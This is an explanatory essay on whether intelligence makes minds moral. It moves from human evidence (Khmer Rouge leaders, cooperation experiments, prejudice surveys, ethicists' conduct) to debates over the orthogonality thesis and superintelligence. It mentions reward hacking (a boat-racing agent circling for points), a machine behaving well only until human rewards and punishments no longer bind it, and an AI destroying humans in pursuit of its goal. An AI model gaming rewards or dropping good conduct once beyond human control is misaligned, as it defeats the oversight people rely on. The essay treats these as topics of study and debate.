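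### Paris and Phnom Penh

The Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, show the same gap between education and decency. They emptied the cities, forced people to work in the fields and abolished money. Up to two million people, perhaps a quarter of the population, died from execution, hunger, disease and overwork. The regime was especially suspicious of educated people, and some Cambodians hid their glasses to avoid looking like intellectuals.

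Several Khmer Rouge leaders had studied in Paris. Khieu Samphan, the head of state, had a doctorate in economics. Ieng Thirith, the minister for social affairs, had studied English literature. Kaing Guek Eav, known as Duch, was a gifted mathematics teacher before he ran the prison where guards tortured and killed at least 12,000 people. He kept careful files on the prisoners and corrected their confessions in red ink.

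Pol Pot, who led the Khmer Rouge, went to Paris to study radio electronics but lost his scholarship after failing his exams. Idi Amin, whose government killed as many as 300,000 people in Uganda in the 1970s, had hardly been to school. But he was cunning enough to hold on to power for eight years, so his lack of schooling is a poor guide to his intelligence.

Hou Yuon and Khieu Samphan both earned doctorates in Paris and wrote about how to help Cambodia's peasants. Both joined the Khmer Rouge. Hou Yuon reportedly objected to emptying the cities, and he disappeared soon after the movement took power. Khieu Samphan became head of state the following year and defended the regime for decades. In 2018, a court in Phnom Penh convicted him of genocide.

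## Does intelligence make people fairer and more cooperative?

Khieu Samphan's doctorate didn't make him humane, but one man's career can't show how intelligence affects people in general. Intelligence might still make most people fairer, either by helping them see that they benefit from treating others well or by leading them to care more about others. The difference matters because people who are fair only for their own benefit will stop once they no longer gain from it.

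### Singer's escalator

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that reasoning tends to make people less selfish, whether or not they want it to. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People who live together have to justify what they do. A hunter who takes the biggest share of the meat can't expect the others to accept "because I want it". He needs a reason that could apply to anyone, such as that he killed the animal.
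2. He then has to accept the same reason when somebody else makes the kill. In doing so, he treats his own interests as one set among many in his tribe.
3. He can go on to notice that his tribe is only one among many, and that nothing about it makes its members' interests more important than those of outsiders.
4. The same reasoning applies to people on the other side of the world and, in Singer's view, to any animal that can suffer.

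Singer compares this to stepping onto an escalator. People may mean to go only a short way, but the reasoning carries them further. He thinks most people find inconsistency uncomfortable, and that logic alone doesn't make them act. He cites the economist Gunnar Myrdal, who found in the 1940s that many white Americans believed in equality and were uneasy about how their country treated Black people.

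The argument's weak point is that people can see that others' interests matter as much as their own without acting on it. A chess player knows that her opponent wants to win as much as she does, and that neither victory matters more to the world, but she can still try to win without contradicting herself. The hunter could also learn to invent impartial-sounding excuses for taking the meat. And he has to justify himself only to people whose complaints he can't ignore, a group that has seldom included slaves.

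### The moral Flynn effect

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that violence has fallen over the centuries and drew on Singer's argument to explain why better reasoning is one of the causes. Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade in much of the industrialised world during the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect after the researcher James Flynn. People improved most on abstract questions. Asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common, a child in 1900 might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, while a modern child says that both are mammals. Pinker suggested that people who are used to thinking abstractly find it easier to step outside their own point of view and imagine being of another race or sex. He called the possible result a "moral Flynn effect".

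Some critics doubt that war has declined. Large wars are so rare, and differ so much in size, that a few peaceful decades prove little. In 2018, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset studied wars between states since 1823 and calculated that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last at least another century before anyone could rule out luck. The long fall in European murder rates is much better documented.

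But Pinker's explanation fits the timing of that fall poorly, because most of it happened before 1900, before the rise in test scores that he relies on. While scores were rising, Europe fought two world wars, and violent crime in the United States climbed steeply from the 1960s to the early 1990s. In Norway, scores began to fall among men born after the mid-1970s, but the murder rate didn't rise when they grew up.

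Pinker credits reasoning with only part of the decline in violence, alongside stronger governments, trade and other changes. Where IQ scores rose as violence fell, better schools or greater wealth might have caused both. The higher scores may not show that people became more intelligent in general, since Flynn himself thought earlier generations scored lower because they were used to more concrete problems, not because they were stupid. Experiments are a better test of whether intelligence changes how people treat each other.

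### Clever players in a repeated game

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, sorted students by intelligence and had them play the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. With the points used in this experiment, they earn:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
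|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 48 | 12 |
| **You defect** | 50 | 25 |

You earn more in that round by defecting, whatever the other player does. But if you both defect, you each get 25 instead of the 48 you would get if you both cooperated.

The students first took a test in which they had to find the missing piece of a pattern. Two days later, the researchers put the high scorers in one session and the low scorers in another, without telling them why. After each round, the same pair had a three-in-four chance of playing another. When a game ended, everyone got a new anonymous partner. The two groups cooperated about equally often in the first few games, but by the end the high scorers were cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time and the low scorers about 40 per cent.

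Cooperation can earn more points here because a game lasts four rounds on average. If your partner cooperates until you defect and then defects for the rest of the game, you can expect 4 × 48 = 192 points by cooperating and 50 + 3 × 25 = 125 by defecting at once. If your partner always defects, you can expect 12 + 3 × 25 = 87 points by cooperating once and then defecting, compared with 100 by defecting throughout. Cooperating is therefore the better bet if there is more than about a 16 per cent chance that your partner is the first kind.

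In another version, the chance of a further round was only one in two, so a game lasted two rounds on average. By the same arithmetic, you would need to be about 38 per cent sure of your partner. Both groups cooperated little in this version, except in one session of high scorers, where cooperation rose. So high scorers were not simply keener to cooperate.

Proto and colleagues also tried games in which nobody could gain by letting a cooperative partner down. In one, a player who did so got 25 points instead of 48. Both groups soon learned to cooperate and kept cooperating. The gap between them appeared only when players had to give up a small gain now to protect a larger one later.

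Low scorers seem to have done worse because of occasional lapses. They were more likely to defect after a round in which both players had cooperated, which gained them 2 points but could then lose them 23 in every later round. Players overall did this only about 2.5 per cent of the time, but partners retaliated, and small differences built up over the session. Proto and colleagues compare these lapses to "goal neglect", where people can state a rule but fail to follow it. High scorers were no more forgiving and, if anything, punished defectors more reliably.

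The researchers later asked students whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice, and the two groups gave similar answers. Agreeable people, by contrast, started out about 10 percentage points more cooperative, but their lead faded as everyone gained experience. Intelligence seems to have changed how well the students pursued their aims rather than the aims themselves.

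Students' cooperation also depended on who they played with. Students in low-scoring sessions cooperated about 14 percentage points less than those in mixed sessions, but students in high-scoring sessions cooperated no more than those in mixed ones. So a minority of high scorers may be enough to teach a group that cooperation is worthwhile.

Older experiments fit this pattern. Jones (2008), in *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, combined the results of repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at American universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every extra 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, an entrance exam that correlates strongly with intelligence. Universities differ in many other ways, such as how rich their students are, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that measured each player's intelligence.

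### When there is no next round

If intelligence helps people cooperate only by showing them that cooperation benefits them, intelligent people should cooperate less when they won't interact again. *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game* reports this pattern. In a single round with a stranger, defecting earns more whatever the other person does, and an intelligent player is more likely to notice this.

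But in a study of about a thousand trainee truck drivers, published in 2009, Stephen Burks and colleagues found that trainees with higher intelligence scores sent more money to strangers. In their game, the first player could send money to a stranger, the researchers increased the amount, and the stranger decided how much to send back. Nobody played the same person again, so a selfish second player would keep everything, and a first player who expected this would send nothing. Jones says we might have expected the less intelligent trainees to be the ones who naively sent money.

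Sending money first might just be a good bet that most people are honest, but the second player isn't betting on anything. In that role, higher scorers returned more than other people did if the first player had been generous. They gave up money to repay a stranger they would never deal with again, which suggests that they cared about more than their own earnings. But they returned less than others if the first player hadn't been generous, so their motive looks like reciprocity rather than kindness.

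### Whom do clever people dislike?

Surveys of prejudice come closer to measuring what people care about, because respondents earn no points for tolerant answers. *The Association of Cognitive Ability with Right-wing Ideological Attitudes and Prejudice* (Onraet, Van Hiel and colleagues, 2015) combined 23 studies of 27,011 people. The average correlation between cognitive ability and prejudice was −0.19, and adjusting for missing unpublished studies hardly changed it. The link was stronger for ethnocentrism, a general hostility to other ethnic groups (−0.28), than for prejudice against particular groups (−0.16).

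If prejudice and intelligence both follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.19 means the most prejudiced tenth of people have an average IQ of about 95, and more than a third of them score above 100. Prejudice is therefore a slightly better sign of low intelligence than psychopathy, but still a poor one.

Low intelligence seems to come before prejudice. *Bright Minds and Dark Attitudes* used British surveys of 15,874 people and found that those who had scored lower on intelligence tests as children expressed more racism as adults. Socially conservative beliefs accounted for much of the link. That doesn't prove the beliefs caused the racism, since something else, such as where people grew up, could have encouraged both.

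Most of this research covered a narrow range of groups, such as ethnic minorities and gay people. *Answering unresolved questions about the relationship between cognitive ability and prejudice* (Brandt and Crawford, 2016) covered a wider range, using a representative sample of 5,914 Americans. People who scored low on cognitive ability were more hostile to groups seen as liberal or unconventional, and to groups whose members didn't choose to belong, such as ethnic minorities. High scorers were more hostile to groups seen as conservative or conventional and whose members did choose to belong, such as Christian fundamentalists. Overall, low and high scorers were about equally biased. Brandt told Medical Xpress (2016) that their measure of ability was essentially a vocabulary test, which correlates well but not perfectly with other tests.

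Equal dislike isn't necessarily equally unfair, because people choose their opinions but not the colour of their skin, and some opinions deserve dislike. But if intelligence made people warmer towards outsiders in general, high scorers should have been less hostile to both kinds of group.

The pattern is even clearer in politics. Cassario, Vallabha and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive ability, but not cognitive reflection, predicts expressing greater political animosity*, analysed two American surveys of 9,035 people in total. People who scored higher on cognitive ability felt colder towards groups on the other side of politics and warmer towards groups on their own, especially if they were liberal. One explanation is that people have to know which groups oppose them before they can dislike them for it, and more able people learn this more easily. In a further sample of 3,498 people, the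 researchers found no such link with cognitive reflection, the habit of checking one's first answer before accepting it.

### Principles and school buses

Saying that people are equal costs much less than giving something up for equality. Wodtke (2016), in *Are Smart People Less Racist?*, compared the two using surveys of more than 20,000 white Americans between 1972 and 2010. The surveys included a ten-word vocabulary test. These are the percentages who agreed with some of the statements:

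| | Lowest-scoring third | Middle third | Highest-scoring third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white children should attend the same schools | 81.6 | 91.2 | 95.8 |
| Whites have no right to segregate neighbourhoods | 63.1 | 75.5 | 84.9 |
| Supports busing children to integrate schools | 27.0 | 20.1 | 22.4 |
| Supports racial preferences in hiring | 15.2 | 8.2 | 13.1 |

High scorers supported the principles much more than low scorers did, but were no more likely to support these policies. They were somewhat more likely to support laws against discrimination in home sales (55 per cent, compared with 48 per cent of the lowest third), but that difference disappeared when Wodtke adjusted for education, family background and other factors.

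Wodtke thinks the results best fit the theory that clever members of a powerful group are better at defending its advantages. In this theory, they avoid crude insults, which cause trouble, and endorse equality in terms that require nothing of them. That may describe some people, but others could sincerely want integrated schools and still think long bus rides are a bad way to get them. We can't tell these people apart from a survey, and opposing a particular policy isn't evidence of bad faith.

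Among whites born well before the civil rights movement of the 1950s and 1960s, high scorers were only slightly more tolerant than low scorers, and on some questions no more tolerant at all. If intelligence alone were enough to make people see that racism is wrong, these high scorers should have seen it too. Perhaps clever people are quick to learn which opinions have become respectable. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* suggests, more kindly, that able people are better at recognising which moral opinions have the stronger arguments behind them. If so, this ability would still depend on someone having made those arguments.

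### Reasoning towards the answer you want

Singer's escalator assumes that people follow an argument wherever it goes. They may instead use their intelligence to reach the conclusion they prefer, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues tested this on 1,111 Americans, in a study published in 2017. Some saw the results of an imaginary trial of a skin cream:

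| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Didn't use it | 107 | 21 |

Of the people who used the cream, 75 per cent got better, compared with 84 per cent of those who didn't use it. The cream seems to work at first glance because 223 is the biggest number, but people who were good with numbers were more likely to notice that the recovery rate was lower with the cream.

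Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the effect of gun control on crime. Numerate people did better than less numerate people mainly when the right answer suited their politics. When it didn't, they were much more likely to accept the answer the table suggested at first glance. As a result, liberals and conservatives who were good with numbers disagreed more about what the table showed than those who were bad with numbers.

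This result became famous, but several attempts to repeat it found a weaker effect or none. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand tested a large random sample of Americans and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. It is also hard to say when such reasoning is a fault, because someone who already has good evidence that a policy works should carefully check a table suggesting that it doesn't.

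So it's doubtful that intelligence makes people more biased, but it may not make them much less biased either. In a 2013 review, Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak concluded that people's tendency to favour their own side when they weigh evidence has very little to do with their intelligence. A clever person who wants to believe that his victims deserve what he does to them is about as likely as anyone else to judge them unfairly.

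### Do ethics professors behave better?

In a 2014 study by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, ethicists behaved no better overall than other philosophers or professors in other subjects. Schwitzgebel and Rust asked several hundred American professors whether they did things like vote, give to charity, donate blood, phone their mothers and answer students' emails. They checked some of the answers against records or by sending emails. If moral reasoning improves people, ethicists should have done better, because they do it for a living.

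The ethicists had stricter opinions. About 60 per cent of them thought it was bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 45 per cent of other philosophers and 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy. But 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33 per cent of the other philosophers and 45 per cent of the professors outside philosophy, and these differences could be due to chance. When Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey in German-speaking countries, ethicists there ate less meat than their colleagues but otherwise behaved much like them.

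These studies compare people who differ in training rather than intelligence, since nearly all professors would score well on an intelligence test. They also concern ordinary decency rather than evil. Still, they count against the escalator, because many of the ethicists accepted the argument against eating meat but ate it anyway.

A later experiment was more encouraging. Schwitzgebel, Brad Cokelet and Singer himself assigned 1,332 students to discuss either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. The share of the students' dining-card purchases that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the first group and stayed the same in the second. Some of the students had also watched a video in favour of vegetarianism, so the argument may not explain the whole drop. But the animals could do nothing for the students in return, so the drop can't have come from students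 realising that they would gain from being kind to animals.

### Fairness to people who can't hit back

People can cooperate with each other and still be unfair to others. For example, the owners of two petrol stations across the road from each other are playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which "cooperating" means that neither cuts prices. Cleverer owners would probably cooperate for longer, at their customers' expense.

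Even between the players, cooperation depends on what each expects of the other. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players how intelligent their partners were. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell, because more intelligent players put less trust in less intelligent partners. In another game, the players had to agree on one of two outcomes that favoured different people, and the more intelligent ones tried to force the outcome they preferred. An intelligent person has even less to gain from treating people well if those people, unlike the partners in these games, can't retaliate.

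Most of the improvement in the repeated games therefore came from making cooperation serve the players' own interests, as it did for Kant's intelligent devils. The findings on truck drivers and the surveys of prejudice suggest that intelligence also has some effect on what people care about, but this effect is smaller and depends on which ideas they encounter. Compassion has no consistent link with test scores.

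The men who wrote the American Constitution in 1787 were among the ablest politicians of their time. They bargained for months and reached a compromise that most of them could accept, but many of them owned slaves, who had no say in it. Benjamin Franklin, one of the delegates, had owned slaves in his forties. But in 1790, a few weeks before he died at 84, he sent Congress a petition against slavery. He had nothing to gain from it, and he was hardly more intelligent than he had been when he owned slaves.

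## Could a highly intelligent mind keep bad aims?

Even the cleverest people are only somewhat cleverer than the rest. A superintelligence, a mind far better than any human's at almost every kind of thinking, might be good for reasons that don't show up in comparisons between people. Several writers have argued that it would probably, or even necessarily, be good.

### Why greater intelligence might bring goodness

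Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google's research laboratory Google X, thinks that human stupidity is more dangerous than machine intelligence. In an interview that The Singju Post (2025) transcribed, he predicted 12 to 15 bad years, starting in about 2027, in which people hungry for money and power would use AI against one another. He expects life to improve once people hand over control to AI completely, which he calls "our salvation". He had explained in an earlier interview with Thought Economics why a very intelligent being might be generous. Put together, his argument is roughly this:

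1. People harm one another largely because they are too stupid to stop competing for things that seem scarce.
2. A far more intelligent being could make plenty of everything. Gawdat imagines picking an iPhone from a tree as easily as an apple.
3. A being that could do this would have no reason to harm people.
4. So people would be safer with such a being in charge.

But an intelligence able to provide for everyone might not want to. Gawdat's model of a generous intelligence is nature, which he says makes more deer and more tigers instead of sacrificing one to the other, but tigers live by killing deer. He also said in the earlier interview that if an AI that didn't care about our interests tried to solve climate change, it would start by getting rid of humans. His remedy was to raise AI well, as parents raise a child. If that's right, an AI's upbringing would make it kind, not its intelligence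 alone.

The philosopher David Pearce connects intelligence with kindness more directly. Pearce, in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, compares a superintelligence to people with mirror-touch synaesthesia, who feel a touch on their own bodies when they see somebody touch another person. He argues as follows:

1. A fully intelligent mind represents the whole world accurately, including what other beings feel.
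2. To represent a pain accurately is to feel it.
3. Nobody wantonly inflicts pain that they feel as their own.
4. So a fully intelligent mind would not wantonly hurt anyone.

Pearce holds a strong version of the limitation thesis. He thinks even ordinary people are a little like sociopaths because they can't fully grasp anyone else's point of view, and he counts this as an intellectual failure as well as a moral one.

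His second premise is doubtful. A mind that had never felt pain could still learn what causes it, how it changes people's behaviour and what they would give up to avoid it. A commenter on Pearce's essay points out that humans understand other people through the same mental processes they use to understand themselves, and that a machine might not work that way. Pearce himself allows that a machine without feelings might fill the world with suffering without understanding what it was doing. He wouldn't call that machine fully intelligent, but it would still cause the suffering. Shared pain doesn't rule out spite either, since the man in the folk tale gave up one of his own eyes to blind his neighbour.

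In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that if intelligence and goals were independent in practice, nobody could regard education as a way of making people morally better. Since he thinks education does make people better, he concludes that intelligence and goals are probably connected. He admits that some Nazis had doctorates and professorships, but says most of them were second-rate scholars who resented better ones, such as the physicist Max Planck and the mathematician David Hilbert.

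Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark both won the Nobel Prize in physics, yet they supported Hitler from the 1920s and campaigned against what they called "Jewish physics". Many of the great scientists who left Germany were Jewish or had Jewish relatives, and the government had forced them out of their jobs, so their leaving isn't evidence that intelligence helped them see that Nazism was wrong. Education might also improve people without improving every possible mind. A lesson about slavery can change a pupil who already dislikes cruelty, but it may do nothing for a mind that doesn't care about cruelty.

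Another argument relies on moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them. It often uses a man whom the philosopher Derek Parfit invented in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The man cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, although he knows that the agony will feel just as bad when it comes. Parfit thought this preference irrational. If he was right, people can be mistaken about what to want, as well as about how to get it. A realist can then argue:

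1. There are truths about what is worth wanting.
2. A sufficiently intelligent mind would discover them, as it would discover truths of mathematics.
3. A mind that recognised these truths would want what is worth wanting.
4. So a sufficiently intelligent mind would not keep bad aims.

But Parfit's man has all the facts, including those about pain and the calendar, and he can plan as well as anyone. If he is irrational, more intelligence of the ordinary kind would not obviously make him rational. The philosopher Sharon Street has argued that someone like this would be strange rather than mistaken if his attitudes were fully coherent.

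Realists can reply that imagining a genius with absurd aims proves little. We can also imagine a genius who denies evolution, but we would expect a real one to accept it. However, someone who denies evolution will make bad predictions, for example about bacteria and antibiotics, and these failures give him a reason to think again. The man who doesn't care about Tuesdays has no such failures to learn from, because he predicts everything correctly and gets what he chose.

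### Reason and the passions

The opposite view, that intelligence doesn't change a mind's basic aims, goes back to David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that reason can tell people what is true and how to get what they want, but can't make them want anything by itself. A thirsty man who discovers his glass contains petrol will put it down, but only because he already wants to avoid being poisoned. Hume said it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger. He thought feeling, rather than logic, keeps people from having such preferences.

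The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed a similar idea about machines, which he called the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence, he means skill at predicting, planning and finding ways to achieve things, which is close to what Aristotle called cleverness. An agent could therefore be brilliant and want only to count the grains of sand on a beach, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

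Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He doesn't think his thesis depends on Hume. Even if some beliefs, such as the belief that killing is wrong, can motivate people by themselves, a very intelligent agent might never acquire those beliefs, or might have other desires strong enough to outweigh them. It might also work so differently from a human that it had nothing we would recognise as beliefs or desires. Bostrom doesn't need to decide whether Parfit's man is irrational, because the man could be extremely intelligent either way.

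Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that people who fear superintelligence use the word "intelligence" in two senses. These people predict that machines will overtake humans in general intelligence, which includes the ability to ask whether a goal makes sense, but then imagine a machine that is good only at reaching its goal. Müller and Cannon say that a machine with every human ability could reconsider its goal as people do, and might see that making paperclips isn't worth the trouble.

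Leonard Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) that an agent may be able to change its goal but have no reason to. An agent that wants only paperclips would consider it a mistake to start caring about something else, because that would lead to fewer paperclips. In a short summary of the paper, Dung compares this to a footballer who wants his team to win and wouldn't want to lose that wish, because he might then join the other side. A machine could therefore write the best ethics papers in the world without acting on any of them. The ethics professors who condemned eating meat but ate it anyway are a mild example of the same thing.

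But people do change their deepest aims. Dung replies that people never give up their most basic drives, such as hunger, and that machines may differ from people. A more important difference seems to be that Franklin wanted many things, including money, reputation and justice, so some of his aims could give him a reason to revise others. The footballer example works best for an agent that wants only one thing.

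### Three ways a machine might become kind

Two years before Bostrom's paper, Fox and Shulman considered three ways in which greater intelligence might make a machine treat people well. They concluded that none was reliable unless people deliberately designed the machine to be benevolent.

The simplest reason a machine might behave well is self-interest. People could watch it, reward it and punish it, so it might behave well just as Kant's devils obey laws that protect them. This would stop working if the machine became so powerful that people's rewards and punishments no longer mattered. In *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, a response to a talk by Fox, Lincoln Cannon (2010) reports that Fox illustrated the problem with horses. People looked after horses while they needed them for work. After cars and tractors replaced them, the number of horses and mules on American farms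 fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960.

A machine might also make itself permanently trustworthy. If people will deal only with a partner who won't betray them later, the machine could benefit from adopting promise-keeping as a final goal and letting others check that it had done so. Bostrom lists this among the few situations in which an agent has good reason to change its own goals. But this would work only if people could reliably inspect the machine's goals and the machine made the change while it still needed people.

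Finally, an intelligent machine might come to care about people for their own sake, much as children often start sharing because adults praise them for it and end up sharing when nobody is looking. Fox doubted that a machine would change this way. According to Cannon, Fox thought that people's values shift because their goals conflict, and that a superintelligence would not have conflicting goals. Fox also pointed out that humans could survive in only a tiny share of the possible arrangements of the universe's atoms, so a machine with some complicated goal of its own would be unlikely to want an arrangement that humans could survive in.

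Cannon agrees that it would be reckless to count on machines becoming kind on their own, but he thinks Fox dismissed the possibility too quickly. The animal rights movement shows that people can come to care about creatures that have no power over them. Many computer programs already balance competing goals, so a superintelligence might do the same. These are good objections to the claim that kindness could never develop, but they give less reason to expect it, because people who campaign for animals already had sympathy to extend, and a machine with conflicting goals might resolve the conflict by becoming less kind.

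### Must knowing that an act is wrong stop you?

Suppose there are moral truths and a superintelligence would know them. Whether it would act on them depends on whether moral judgments necessarily motivate, which philosophers also dispute when they discuss psychopaths. Motivational internalists think anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must feel at least some motivation not to do it, and externalists deny this.

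The argument that a superintelligence must be good needs both realism and internalism. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65 per cent of philosophers who specialise in the nature of morality accepted realism or leaned towards it, while 41 per cent favoured internalism and 45 per cent externalism. If the specialists' answers to the two questions were unrelated, about 27 per cent would accept both realism and internalism (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the real figure is probably lower. A survey can't settle who is right, but it shows that the argument relies on an unusual combination of views.

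Many internalists claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. Even if a moral judgement always provides some motivation, other motives can be stronger, as when a thief feels guilty but takes the purse anyway.

Dung argues that even the strongest form of internalism would not protect anyone. Strong internalists accept that a professor of ethics could give excellent moral advice and be completely unmoved by it, but they say he isn't really judging anything to be wrong and is only using the words as other people do. If a machine announced that killing is wrong and then turned everybody into paperclips, they would conclude that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but that would not have prevented the deaths.

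*The domain of orthogonality* defends the opposite view. It argues that if moral truths are motivating in themselves, many combinations of high intelligence and bad goals are impossible, so a large part of Bostrom's graph should be empty. This is a serious objection to the idea of an evil machine that understands everything. If fully understanding that killing is wrong includes being moved not to kill, a machine with no such motivation doesn't fully understand this. But it might still predict and explain people's moral judgements perfectly, and do well on any test of reasoning. If its conduct were the only sign of its ignorance, internalists would be arguing in Wootton's circle, inferring the ignorance from the conduct and then using it to explain the conduct.

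### Does acting at all commit an agent to morality?

Some followers of Kant start from what it takes to be an agent rather than from knowledge of moral facts. A 2015 essay from Oxford University Press suggests that, if Kant is right, the values of rational superintelligences will converge. Curiosity might bring this about. Every rational agent wants knowledge, because knowledge helps with any goal, and a mind trying to understand the whole universe might discover a God or a cosmic purpose that changed what it wanted. The essay offers this only as a possibility. There may be no such purpose, or it may have nothing to do with human welfare.

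Christine Korsgaard developed a much more detailed argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). In outline, it runs:

1. A being that can reflect on its desires has to decide whether they give it good reasons to act.
2. It decides by considering who it takes itself to be, such as a parent, a teacher or a citizen.
3. Those roles can give it reasons only if it values something more basic, its own nature as a being that needs reasons. Korsgaard calls this its humanity.
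4. Reasons are essentially public, so it can't consistently value its own humanity and ignore everyone else's.
5. So any being that acts for reasons is committed to morality.

Many critics reject the fourth step. My toothache gives me a reason to see a dentist. I can understand that your toothache gives you the same kind of reason without thinking that I have any reason to drive you there.

In his reply to Korsgaard, printed in the same book, the philosopher G.A. Cohen described a member of the Mafia who lives by a code of strength and honour. When the code requires him to do something hideous and he is tempted not to, he feels the same sense of obligation that a decent person feels about morality. Korsgaard accepted that the man has a kind of obligation, but thought that if he reflected for long enough, he would see that he had to give up his role. Cohen's example makes that hard to believe,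 because the man can reflect on his life and still prefer it.

In 2006, David Enoch raised another problem. Even if agents must accept morality, someone could be content to be a "shmagent", who is like an agent but without the part that brings moral commitments. Kantians can answer that people have no such choice, since even deciding not to be an agent is something an agent does. That may be right about people, but an engineer might build a machine that makes excellent plans and never asks whether its goals give it good reasons. Korsgaard's argument wouldn't apply to that machine. A contradiction in an agent's values also wouldn't necessarily stop it from acting on them.

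### Possible and probable

None of these arguments shows that a highly intelligent mind with bad aims is impossible. But the orthogonality thesis would be true whether one superintelligence in a billion had bad aims or almost all of them did. Bostrom himself points out that a combination of intelligence and goals can be possible but hard to build.

How often intelligent minds have bad aims depends on what produces their aims. Fox's point about atoms seems to show that bad aims would be common, since most possible goals leave no room for people. But that conclusion depends on treating a machine's goal as a random pick from all possible goals. Most books aren't gibberish, even though most possible strings of letters are, because writers don't choose letters at random.

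Dung thinks that reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI, gives some support to the orthogonality thesis. The system receives a score, called a reward, for what it does, and training adjusts it to earn more. Engineers can use this method to make a system good at earning almost any reward, as long as the reward isn't too rare. In 2016, for example, OpenAI described a system that learned to play a boat-racing game in a way its designers didn't want. It skilfully collected points by going round in circles and never finished the race.

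This is evidence about narrow skills. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to solve a wide range of real problems from any reward whatsoever. If a system can learn such broad abilities only from certain rewards, then having them would partly limit its aims. He also treats the reward as the system's goal, but a system might learn to pursue something else that happened to earn rewards during training.

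The philosopher Peter Railton suspects that broad abilities bring moral ones with them. He suggests people learn to notice what matters ethically much as they learn to notice other important facts. If so, a very capable machine would normally acquire both kinds of sensitivity, and it would be hard to remove one without damaging the other. Railton points to the cognitive problems of psychopaths, but those problems are often specific, and psychopathy is almost unrelated to general intelligence. Dung adds that noticing what is ethically important is not the same as caring about it.

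### From people to other minds

Among people, higher scores on intelligence tests go with somewhat less violence and prejudice. This trend may not extend to machines, because a trend within one group can depend on something that only its members share. Among schoolchildren, for example, bigger feet go with better reading because older children have both, but the trend does not extend to other animals.

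Almost all people have social emotions that evolved in small groups, such as sympathy and shame. Hume remarked that nobody would tread on a stranger's gouty toes as willingly as on the pavement. People also spend years with adults who teach them how to behave, and they depend on others for food, company and protection. Greater intelligence could well make people like this less cruel, by helping them foresee harm or realise that foreigners feel pain too. A mind with the same intelligence but no sympathy might foresee the harm and not care about it.

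Bostrom imagines a space of all possible minds, in which human minds form a small cluster. He says that someone looking at the brains of Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill side by side might not be able to tell which was whose, even though the two people may seem very different. A machine's mind could differ from both of theirs much more than theirs differ from each other. We therefore can't learn much about minds in general by studying people.

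Some tyrants have been clever, but that doesn't show that a clever machine would want to rule. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that people's desire to dominate comes from evolution rather than intelligence.

Machines that learn from human writing are a harder case because they aren't completely alien. Bostrom thought a digital copy of a human brain might inherit the person's motives, although copying errors or later improvements could corrupt them. A system trained on text has a looser connection to people. It learns a lot about what they value, so it probably gains some moral understanding, but whether it also acquires their values depends on how it is trained.

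### Do people expect intelligent machines to be good?

The public seems to partly share Gawdat's optimism. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, ran nine studies with 3,895 people, most of them British. In one, participants read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. Some then learned that a breakthrough had raised its or his intelligence from very low to superhuman. They now expected OmegaAI to be about 1.1 points more moral on a seven-point scale, but Tom only about 0.2 points more.

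The participants might have meant only that a more intelligent machine would understand morality better, which is reasonable. In later studies, Myers and Everett therefore asked separately about moral understanding and about motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid harm. They also told participants to think of intelligence purely as the ability to achieve goals, much as Bostrom does. In one of these studies, with 362 people, the leap in intelligence greatly increased the moral motivation participants expected of OmegaAI (d = 1.07) and had about half as much effect for Tom (d = 0.56). Participants also trusted OmegaAI much more (d = 1.05), while their trust in Tom hardly changed.

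Some of this may be more sensible than it looks. Both characters started with very low intelligence, and a machine that understands almost nothing can't try to be fair. The participants might not expect an already clever machine to become kinder if it became brilliant. One of the questions about motivation also mentioned being unbiased, which takes skill as well as good intentions.

In the last study, participants thought greater intelligence would make the AI both more trustworthy (d = 0.78) and more dangerous (d = 0.46). In other studies, greater intelligence made the AI seem slightly less dangerous or had no clear effect on how dangerous it seemed.

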